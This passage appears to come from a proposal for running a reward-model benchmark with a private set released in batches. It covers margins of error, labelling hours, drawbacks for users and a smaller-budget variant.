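Each item stays private for 18 months. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 1.8 points on the full private set and 3.2 points on one batch. The host would test closed judges only on the batch it is about to publish, since their providers will see the prompts. If a reward model's unexplained drop on a new batch exceeds its margin of error, the host would mark the older score on the leaderboard as possibly inflated.

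Labelling takes most of the work. Islam and colleagues' experts took about 24 minutes per question. If reward-model items take as long and two people check each one, a batch of 600 needs 480 hours, and rechecking 100 items needs another 80. At two batches a year, that comes to 1,120 hours, or roughly two thirds of a full-time job. Building the first 1,800 items would take about 1,440 hours before that. Collecting prompts and discarding bad candidates would add to these totals. The reruns take little work by comparison, because scoring a new batch with 20 conventional reward models requires only 48,000 scores if each item has four responses.

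This approach also has drawbacks for users. Developers would wait months for a second official score, and outsiders couldn't check a label until the host published its batch. If the private set had six equal subsets, each would contain only 300 items, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points at 80% accuracy. Someone choosing a reward model only for factual questions would need a larger factuality subset or a test of their own.

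A host with less money could halve the size of each batch, which would widen the margins of error by about 40%. It should still keep the reruns, because without them nobody could tell whether a lower score on a new batch came from harder items or from overfitting to the old ones.
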